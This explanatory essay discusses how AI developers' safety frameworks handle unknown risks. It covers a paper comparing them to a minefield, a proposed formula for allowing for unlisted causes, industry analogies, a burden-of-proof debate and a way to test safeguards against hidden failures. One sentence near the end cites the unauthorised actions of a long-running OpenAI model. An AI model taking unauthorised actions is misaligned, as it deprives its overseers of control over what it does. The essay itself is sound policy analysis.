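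In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should also allow for risks they can't yet detect. The paper is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, but its authors do not speak for the whole institute. They compare developers to a company crossing a minefield, which must avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and protect itself against those it can't detect yet. They reviewed five developers' frameworks, none later than March 2025, and found that most tried to address detectable risks but that protection against undetected ones was largely absent.

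Their clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI. The company left this risk out of its commitments because the risk was not yet understood well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding is no reason to treat a risk as small, which seems right. Anthropic's compliance framework now covers harmful manipulation, but the general problem of leaving out poorly understood risks remains.

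One proposal is for developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including unknown risks, along with the reliability of their safeguards and the amount of risk they would accept. Its proponents think that when the risk is unknown, a guess is better than no estimate, because others can criticise it. They point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

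An industry with a long record could base its allowance for unknown causes on past accidents:

total risk = risk from listed causes / (1 − share of harm from unlisted causes)

If investigators found that unlisted causes had produced 20% of past harm, the ministry's estimate would rise from one in 50,000 to one in 40,000. If the share were 90%, it would rise to one in 5,000. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so any figure for this share would be mostly a guess. Like the last step in the ministry's model, that guess could largely determine the result. Publishing it would help readers see where people disagree, but not who is right.

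The comparison with mature industries also has limits. Collman and colleagues mention that petroleum companies call risks "known" if they have formally documented them, and "unknown" if the institution did not expect them, even if somebody knew about them. Many of these "unknown" risks are unknown knowns, which better communication can uncover. Nuclear plants are a closer comparison, because their backup systems can often cope with new kinds of failure. But those systems, like lifeboats, protect against unknown causes of a known harm.

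Critics accept that unknown risks are a reasonable cause for concern but deny that this settles who bears the burden of proof. Anyone can say that a new technology might have unimagined dangers, but delaying it might also cost lives in ways nobody has foreseen. On this view, people who want governments to halt development must show that an unforeseen catastrophe is reasonably likely before developers would notice and stop. Critics also see a benefit in frameworks that cover only known risks, because a specific promise is easier to examine and improve than a vague assurance of safety.

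The opposing worry is that rules written around documented problems will always lag behind new ones. A developer that has fixed every problem it knows about has given little evidence that its system is free of others.

The critics are right that an unspecified danger does not justify a safety margin on its own. But developers have repeatedly found behaviour that their tests missed, including the unauthorised actions of OpenAI's long-running model, and some harms would be irreversible. These facts justify more caution with a system that has new abilities and access to critical infrastructure than with a slightly better translation tool. They don't determine how large the margin should be or justify stopping all development.

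Part of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could keep some newly discovered failures secret from the people who design safeguards, then check whether the safeguards stop them. Stopping nine out of ten would be some evidence that the safeguards also work against problems their designers have not imagined, while stopping only one would give the developer a specific reason to demand a larger safety margin. Because somebody had already found the hidden failures, even a good result would probably overstate how well the safeguards work against failures nobody has found.
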